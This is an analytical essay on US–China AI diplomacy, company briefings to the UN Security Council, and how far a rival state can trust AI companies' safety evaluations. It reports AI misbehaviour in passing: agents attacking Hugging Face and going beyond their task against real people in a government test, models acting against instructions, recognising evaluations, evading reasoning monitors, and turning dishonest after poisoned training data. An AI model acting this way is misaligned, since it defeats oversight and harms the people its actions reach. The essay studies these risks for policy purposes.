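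The governments mostly answered with concerns of their own. China compared AI to a "runaway horse" that countries had to keep under control, while the American delegate objected to AI's use for censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China's ambassador also wanted leading technology companies to avoid developing technology that risked serious consequences. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the meeting that his country would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. Britain had announced the summit in June, before Clark spoke to the council.

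Seventeen months later, in December 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Security Council nearly the opposite. He was one of two outside experts to speak at a meeting chaired by the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, LeCun said there was no evidence that current AI poses an existential risk, or even much more of a threat than search engines and textbooks. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence, probably within a decade or two, but thought they would "do our bidding and remain under our control".

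In his speech, LeCun asked governments to help train a free, universal open-source model in data centres around the world, and to align their regulations to avoid hindering such models. Meta was then the best-known Western developer of open models. The main figures in the speech measured popularity. He said that Meta's Llama models had been downloaded 650 million times and that other developers had published 85,000 models derived from them. He agreed that developers must test their models rigorously but gave no test results.

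A diplomat at both meetings would have heard two well-qualified people give contradictory advice, each in line with his employer's strategy. Without test results, the diplomat could only have chosen between them by reputation. Later events have supported Clark's concerns. LeCun told the Security Council that current systems could not really reason or plan, and 19 months later OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face.

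### Two private meetings in Geneva

In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings.

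People who attended told the newspaper that they had discussed the dangers of AI, possible technical cooperation and policy proposals. They said the proposals contributed to discussions around the Security Council meeting that July and the British summit in November. Government officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the talks.

No major Chinese AI company, such as ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu, took part, so American engineers could not ask Chinese counterparts how a particular model had behaved. Academics from Tsinghua may have been better placed than company staff to pass ideas to Chinese officials, but they did not have the companies' findings to share.

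The claim that the meetings influenced policy comes from participants talking anonymously about their own work. It is plausible for the British summit but less so for the Security Council, which met in the same month as the first Geneva meeting. The newspaper did not report any exchange of test results. From what is public, the companies seem to have been getting to know Chinese experts and trying out ideas, which takes much less trust than reporting on an unreleased model.

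In November 2023, a month after the second meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, which resulted in the disappointing session of May 2024, also in Geneva. The private meetings may have helped lead to that agreement. But at the same summit they also restored military contacts and cooperation against drug trafficking, so a general effort to repair relations explains the AI talks at least as well.

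### Dialogues led by scientists and think tanks

Academics and think tanks were holding their own US–China meetings during the same period, and they published more of the results.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023. The conveners included Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two scientists from Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants published a list of red lines for AI. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and no system should be able to help people design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they proposed that national AI safety authorities work together on measures such as incident reporting and contingency plans.

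The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who both knew how to reach officials in their own governments. The dialogue has covered military AI, a subject many safety experts prefer to avoid. Participants also produced a shared glossary of AI terms, the kind of modest technical work Guest and colleagues recommend.

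These dialogues have advantages that the Geneva meetings lacked, at least in public. Outsiders can read the red lines, see who signed them and ask whether a government or company later adopted any. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have also continued through the balloon crisis and several rounds of export controls, long enough for participants to build working relationships.

Academic scientists can propose that no AI system should deceive its developers, but they usually don't know what happened inside a company such as OpenAI last month. Company staff may know that one of their models recently deceived its developers. One way to fill this gap would be to include them in a dialogue that someone else runs, which would also make the dialogue less dependent on one company's continued interest.

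### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies addressed the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, and Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. Bengio also spoke, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. A French concept note had set two subjects, the malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models.

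The UN Security Council meeting on AI could have brought together companies from both sides of the US-China rivalry. *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited to make statements. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek would take part. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, presented the invitations as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role.

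The Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, probably did not speak to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Bengio told the Council but mentions nobody from either company. A Chinese state news agency is unlikely to have left out a Chinese company's speech. It is unclear whether the companies declined, their government discouraged them or the plan changed for some other reason.

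Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He called for common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. He also wanted fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new threats.

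Amodei proposed three kinds of cooperation. States would start with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would build systems to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. They would also adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of incidents that mattered to global security.

The ban attracted the most attention, as in Stanciuc (2026), *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*. It would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. But the convention has no inspectors, so verification is the more valuable part of Amodei's proposal and by far the hardest to achieve.

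Delangue agreed that the world needed better standards for disclosing incidents but disagreed with the other two about where the danger lay. He was most concerned about an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted wider use of open-source AI and said companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely to themselves. Among other things, he suggested making it mandatory to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

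Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, while Delangue warned against letting science-fiction imagery and fear-based stories drive decisions. Both had commercial reasons for their positions, since Anthropic sells closed models and Hugging Face hosts open ones. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that a few well-funded companies would find it easiest to meet the testing requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic favour.

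Incident reporting was the main point of agreement. Bengio also supported it, and asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. The 2023 workshop at Berkeley had not settled that definition.

### How much of it was evidence

The three executives mostly gave the Security Council proposals and warnings. They also made some factual claims, but few of these came from safety tests.

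Altman said that OpenAI did not feel trapped in a race: "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past." This would be useful evidence if foreign officials could check it, but news reports of the speech do not mention which model he meant or how long the delay lasted. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. A company may prepare a release for months, so the timing does not prove insincerity, but a sceptical listener in Beijing would surely notice it.

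Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. In the published extracts, he gave no comparison to support this. He also described a molecular machine that Anthropic had recently announced, which might be a new way to edit genes. He presented it as an example of AI's benefits, although it was a research result.

Delangue gave the most specific evidence. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend Hugging Face during the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead. This was one company's experience in an emergency, and a controlled test might give a different result. But Delangue made a concrete claim that the makers of the closed models could dispute, and he gave governments an example of how safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder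 the victims.

Bengio, the independent scientist on the panel, told the Security Council more about how company models tend to behave than the companies did. He said that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, which was the closest any speaker came to presenting evaluation findings.

The executives may have mentioned a test result that reporters left out, but it cannot have been prominent. A short public speech is also a poor setting for technical findings, which need an explanation of the test conditions and time for questions. If the companies wanted to promote common standards, they used the occasion sensibly. But PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

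Whatever their motives, the AI leaders who warned the UN gave China little new information about any particular model. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman citing past rivals who came together over a powerful new technology. In the nuclear case, at least, those rivals also exchanged data.

### The governments' proposal came first

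American and Chinese officials were already discussing an incident channel while the companies were preparing their speeches. The discussions grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Trump and Xi considered an official AI dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander treated the result as an agreement to hold talks, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say the two governments did not formalise it at the time.

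Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. The next events came quickly:

- On 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators continuous access.
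- On 14 September, China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Chinese authorities released a new version of their own AI safety framework the same day.
- On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.
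- On 23 September, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for incident reporting.
- On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi met in Washington.

Bessent announced the notification proposal three days before the speeches, so the speeches could not have inspired it. Roytburg notes that the proposal is similar to what Amodei requested.

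The companies could still have influenced the proposal earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic staff took part in the 2023 workshop that recommended crisis hotlines and incident sharing, and companies may also have advised the Treasury in private. But the proposal has too many possible sources to credit it to one company. The scientists who met in Venice also recommended incident reporting, and the United States and the Soviet Union had opened a hotline six decades earlier.

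The accidental attack on Hugging Face in July may have mattered more than any recommendation. Lim and Kok say that calls for independent evaluations and common standards became more urgent after it. Officials who heard about it could have seen for themselves why two nuclear powers might want to explain such an event to each other quickly.

News accounts do not mention anyone from an AI company taking part in the talks between Bessent and He. Lim and Kok say the plan lacks private-sector involvement. The proposals at the Security Council would have included more people.

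| Who proposed it | Who would receive the information | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | The American and Chinese governments | AI incidents that could threaten national security |
| Altman | Governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts | Incidents, new vulnerabilities and other threats |
| Amodei | States in general | Incidents that matter to global security |
| Delangue | The global community | Full records of what AI agents did |

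Bessent's version is the narrowest, which probably made it easier to discuss with China. But a government can report an incident only if it knows about it. Suppose a swarm of AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network. The White House could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, but it would need the American company's records to explain what the agents were doing and whether they had stopped. If the company took two days to inform the White House, US officials could tell Beijing little over the hotline until then.

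Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the Brookings talks, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism would not require the two sides to trust each other first. They would need named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents. Company engineers could help a great deal with classifying incidents, but governments would have to arrange the contacts, which they have not always managed to do. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

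### From the Washington summit to November

The Washington summit left the plan unfinished. On the morning he met Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. This does not contradict Wu's report that both sides agreed to set up the channel, since they could have agreed without signing a document.

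In November, about seven weeks after the proposal, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that the United States had established a new dialogue with China on "SI", the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. He said it should protect both countries from possible dangers and prevent misunderstandings. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were still establishing the hotline.

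This is slower than the companies would have liked, but the 1963 hotline agreement was not signed until eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The bigger uncertainty is whether anyone will use the new line. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could be an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but doubted that it would reduce competition much.

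### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

In October 2026, between the Washington summit and Bessent's speech, OpenAI received a visit from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and international cooperation. In 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Concordia AI can therefore discuss safety practices in some technical detail and pass useful ideas to Chinese developers.

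The visit came only weeks after US agencies had accused leading Chinese AI firms of copying American models. A visit from DeepSeek would have been much more awkward for OpenAI's lawyers, and probably for both governments. A safety organisation that does not sell a rival model is easier to host. In this respect, Concordia AI resembles the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which could accept the seismologists' project after the foreign ministry had found it unacceptable.

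The visit is evidence that contact was still possible when relations were tense, but not that OpenAI shared unpublished findings or that anything its staff told their guests reached the Chinese government. One visit is closer to the start of a working relationship, but the meetings could become a channel if the same people meet again next year and the year after.

### How to tell whether the companies had influence

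Historians can trace Thomas Neff's uranium proposal from his conversation with a Soviet official to a programme that ran for 20 years. No public statement by an AI company can be traced to a result in the same way.

Some apparent signs of influence are weak. Roytburg observes that Xi's remark in Washington about human control closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same wording in October 2023, so Xi had no need to borrow it from them. Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist who spoke alongside Clark in 2023, told the Security Council that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle 16 months later, but the United States, Britain and France had already adopted it for their own weapons in 2022.

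The companies' warnings seem to have affected how governments argue. Ed Miliband cited them at the Security Council in support of government control. A minister can use such warnings to answer the claim that regulation is a plot against industry. But Britain already favoured international work on AI safety, so he was using the warnings to support an existing policy.

Beijing's reaction matters more for confidence building, and the public part of it was hostile. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for caution but also described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. A Chinese official could reasonably read the essay as a request that everyone slow down while America stayed ahead. Eleven days later, Amodei asked China and the 14 other members of the Security Council to cooperate. Velikhov and Cochran also came from rival countries, but Cochran had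 not told Soviet leaders that their country's success would endanger the world.

The private talks could have gone better than the public ones without outsiders knowing. Participants in unofficial dialogues usually agree not to reveal who said what, which makes them more willing to speak but also removes evidence that the talks worked. For example, if a Tsinghua professor took an Anthropic engineer's idea from Geneva to a ministry in Beijing, the official who adopted it might never learn where it came from, and the professor could not publicly credit the engineer.

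Secrecy also makes failures hard to count. Participants who think a meeting succeeded have a reason to tell a journalist, while those who only exchanged platitudes have little to report. The Financial Times article is therefore reasonable evidence that the Geneva meetings happened and that some people valued them, but poor evidence of how useful such meetings usually are. There may have been many other meetings that went unreported. Until more is known, it seems fair to treat private contacts as a small effort with unknown benefits, and to be sceptical of anyone who claims to know that they changed policy.

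The question may be harder to settle than it was for Pugwash. Researchers learned about Soviet thinking from government archives that opened after the Cold War and from interviews with retired scientists. Some American officials' notes on the 2023 meetings may also become public eventually. But OpenAI and Anthropic have no similar duty to open their files, so evidence from the companies may depend on what former employees remember and are free to say.

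## Whether a rival state can believe a company's evaluation findings

Suppose an OpenAI engineer told a Chinese official at a meeting in Geneva that a test had shown a new model could not break into power grids. The official would want to know whether OpenAI would have said the same thing if the model could.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, so each can believe the other's hand signal. A company and a foreign government may be in a similar position when the company warns of a runaway AI agent, since both would suffer if the agent did serious damage. But a company that calls its own model safe usually benefits if people believe it, even when the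 model is dangerous, so the claim carries little information.

A signal that requires sacrifice is more credible, but only if a dishonest sender would lose more by sending it than an honest one. A company might spend $10 million on a polished safety report, but a company with a dangerous model could do the same. Inviting a hostile expert to test the model is a better signal, because a company with a safe model would lose some time and secrecy, while a company with a dangerous one would probably have the danger discovered and made public.

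### How far a report should change a state's mind

In an example with invented numbers, a state thinks a foreign company's new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It also thinks that, without an audit, the company would report "safe" 95% of the time if the model were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. The false "safe" reports need not all be lies, because weak tests can also miss a danger.

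If there were 200 such models, half of them dangerous, the company would call 95 of the safe ones and 60 of the dangerous ones safe. Of those 155 reassuring reports, 95 would be true, so the state should be about 61% confident that the model is safe, only slightly more than the 50% it started with.

If an audit cuts the 60% to 10%, only 105 reports are reassuring and 95 of them are still true, so the state's confidence rises to about 90%. The table shows these two cases and two in which the company reports danger. All the figures are illustrative.

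| Report | How often the company makes it when it is true | How often it makes it when it is false | What the state should believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", without an audit | 95% | 60% | 61% likely to be safe |
| "Safe", with an audit | 95% | 10% | 90% likely to be safe |
| "Dangerous", with little to gain from exaggerating | 40% | 5% | 89% likely to be dangerous |
| "Dangerous", with something to gain from exaggerating | 40% | 30% | 57% likely to be dangerous |

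By Bayes' theorem, the state multiplies its starting odds that the model is safe by the rate of "safe" reports for safe models divided by the rate for unsafe ones. This ratio is about 1.6 for the unaudited company and 9.5 for the audited one. Almost all of the improvement comes from fewer unsafe models being reported as safe. If the unaudited company reported "safe" for 100% of safe models instead of 95%, the state's confidence would rise only from 61% to 62.5%.

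Rival states rarely start at even odds on whether a model is safe. A state that is already 80% sure the model is dangerous would be only 28% confident that it is safe after a reassuring unaudited report, but 70% confident after an audited one. The state also has to trust the audit. If it starts at even odds and thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor is useless, it must assume that a dangerous model has a 35% chance of getting a reassuring report, and it ends up only 73% confident that the model is safe.

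A report of danger can be persuasive without an audit, because a company that wants to sell a model would seldom call it dangerous for no reason. The report is less persuasive if the company gains from exaggerating, as the last row of the table shows. Exaggeration also makes the company's reassurances less credible. A company that reports danger for 30% of its safe models calls only 70% of them safe, so its unaudited "safe" report would leave the state's estimate at about 54%.

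In 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its own safety framework. A model can reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In December, the British AI Security Institute gave two Astra models only a goal, and they broke into its hardened test network using techniques they had worked out themselves. A foreign government would have been right to take OpenAI's warning seriously.

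### What an honest tester can miss

The 10% in the audited case is optimistic, because even a skilled and honest tester can reach the wrong conclusion about an AI model.

Testers can have difficulty knowing which model they have tested, whereas the physicists who measured the Soviet warhead in 1989 knew that it was in the tube in front of them. A tester who sends questions to a model over the internet sees only the answers, and the company could be running a different version for its customers. This can happen without deceit, since companies often update their models and safeguards. As a partial remedy, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. An inspector could then confirm that the tested file matched the published code, but would still need a way to check that the company's data centres were running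 that file.

Tests can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. The model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A tester who tried once would probably have seen it fail. The results also depended on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the institute let it use. A company that wanted a reassuring result could stop testing early and would not have to falsify anything.

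Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This is a particular problem for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model may avoid deceiving anyone during a test only because it has recognised the test.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. But according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR worried that evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) could weaken the assessment of the model's alignment.

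Newer models have not made a company's evaluation findings easier to believe. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra recorded more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, but they give a foreign reader good reason to doubt the company's reassuring results. Even a company that never lies can only report how its model behaved in testing, which may differ from how it behaves elsewhere.

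More realistic tests might be harder for a model to recognise, but they can be dangerous. Britain's AISI gave AI agents internet access in a cyber test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring.

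Finally, a company may have a model that nobody outside knows about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and assesses the risk that such agents might start operating outside the company's control. The exercise shows that companies can open their internal systems to outsiders. But the four companies took part voluntarily, and a government that worries about a secret model will worry most about companies that decline. No Chinese company took part.

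### Tests by a competitor

A competitor has the skill to find a model's faults and a commercial reason to look for them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies relaxed some of their safeguards so that these would not interfere with the tests.

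OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one test. They were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a model to ignore its safety training. On a test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more but made more things up. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the best behaved of the models. The other three OpenAI models were more likely to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons.

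Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the rest easier to believe. OpenAI also acknowledged the limits of its tests. It had developed some of the attacks against its own models and replayed them on Claude, so they might have missed other weaknesses in Claude. In one scenario, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader, which a less scrupulous competitor could have ignored.

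The tests covered only models already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before it published the results. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had tried to reach a more formal agreement. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have been able to query the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

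In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) writes that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who was writing for investors, points to some likely obstacles. Testers would learn where a competitor's model was weak. They could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is known as distillation. And if a company released a model after a competitor had warned it in writing, anyone the model harmed could use the warning in court.

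The first two obstacles would probably be much greater between an American company and a Chinese one. American agencies had just accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distilling American models, and a tester from one of those firms would need the same kind of access that distillation requires. Tests between two American companies are easier to arrange but less useful for reassuring Beijing. Chinese officials might accept that OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely but still suspect that both would protect the United States.

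### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can see models, data and staff that a competitor would never see. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, outsiders should see the private evidence and report their conclusions. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

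METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may tell readers that Anthropic had something removed, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

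These terms soon had a serious test when METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

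Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Those developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the redactions were partly meant to keep information from companies in China, the country that would most need convincing.

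METR's record suggests that it does not simply endorse the company it reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey Anthropic cited was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was more favourable. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

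An American regulator could reasonably put a lot of weight on such reviews, but a Chinese official would have more doubts. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week study, apart from free use of its models, but the company chose its evaluator. An evaluator who relies on interviews and internal documents could also be misled by employees with something to hide, much as the visiting biologists were in Moscow. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability matters most to a rival, and little of the evidence from inside Anthropic is repeatable.

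### Government institutes

Government testers do not sell models and can put more pressure on a company than a non-profit can. The British institute's December 2026 report on OpenAI's Astra models illustrates what such testers can add.

The institute built its test network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take over the administrator's account in the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

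The report discusses reasons for caution at length. The setup error that gave the models a head start was a router fault that let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems. The institute had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. But the institute noted that a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have made the models more successful.

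Chinese experts cannot rerun the test, because they don't have the network or versions of the models with the safeguards turned off. They still have a decent reason to believe the result, because Britain is an American ally and yet was publishing bad news about an American product. The institute had also reported its own accident with AI agents in August, which an organisation mainly concerned with its image would have preferred to keep quiet.

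A reassuring result would be much harder to accept. If the institute had found that Astra could not break into anything, Beijing might suspect Britain of helping the United States hide a weapon. The National Cyber Security Centre's involvement improves the test but would do little to reassure Chinese defence officials, because the centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

### Models that a rival can test itself

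The simplest way for a government to avoid trusting a foreign tester is to test the model itself, and governments on both sides have started doing so. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on a test of whether they can turn a known software weakness into a working attack.

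A rival state can check a company's findings most easily when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download it. A government can run the model on its own computers, retrain it to remove the safeguards and repeat a test as often as it likes. It doesn't need the developer to cooperate or be honest, and it knows exactly which file it has tested.

The main drawback is that the most capable models are usually closed. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. In later tests it found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in cyber ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

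Chinese researchers have tested American models as well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025) reported on 18 models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. The laboratory used a risk framework it had written with Concordia AI. The framework rates models green if they are suitable for routine use and yellow if they need stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is rated red, its developer should stop developing or releasing it until the risk has been reduced.

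No model reached the red zone. The results varied by type of risk:

| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Strategic deception; copying itself to other machines | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

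The laboratory also tested whether groups of agents would collude in fraud, but did not assign that risk to a zone. It warned that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually getting worse in newer models.

A February update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 newer models and five types of risk. Eight of the models were Chinese, and the other five were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two from Google. In hacking exercises, the models quickly solved the easier problems but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from mistakes. In a separate experiment, making 1 to 5% of a model's training data faulty was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that picked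 up bad habits as they worked.

The finding about hacking was soon out of date. Liu and colleagues stopped adding models at the end of January, and by April Mythos Preview had completed the British institute's 32-step attack. The results may differ because the model was better, the test was more generous, or both. Either way, a government that took reassurance from the finding in February could have been misled by summer.

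These Shanghai reports are probably the best existing evidence about American models from Beijing's point of view, because a state-backed Chinese laboratory chose and ran the tests. American readers also have some reason to take them seriously, since the headline results do not present Chinese models as safe and American ones as dangerous. For part of the 2025 work, the laboratory used Inspect, free testing software from the British institute, so experts in China and Britain can already run tests in the same format and argue about the results. That is a useful start on shared technical concepts.

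Outside laboratories can usually test a closed model only as the company sells it. If a safeguard makes the model refuse a task, the tester may not learn whether the model could have done it. Testers can also lose access, as foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models did in June 2026.

### What an adversary could accept

Almost any of these routes can work for alarming findings. If a competitor, METR or the British institute told Chinese officials that an American model was dangerous, the officials would have little reason to suspect a trick, unless they thought the warning was meant to justify American spending or restrictions.

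None of the methods of reassurance tried so far would give China strong grounds to believe that a closed American model is safe. The US is in a somewhat better position with Chinese models because it can download many of them and test them itself. A Chinese company that publishes its weights but never attends an international meeting may therefore give the US better evidence than China gets from an American company whose chief executive addresses the UN Security Council.

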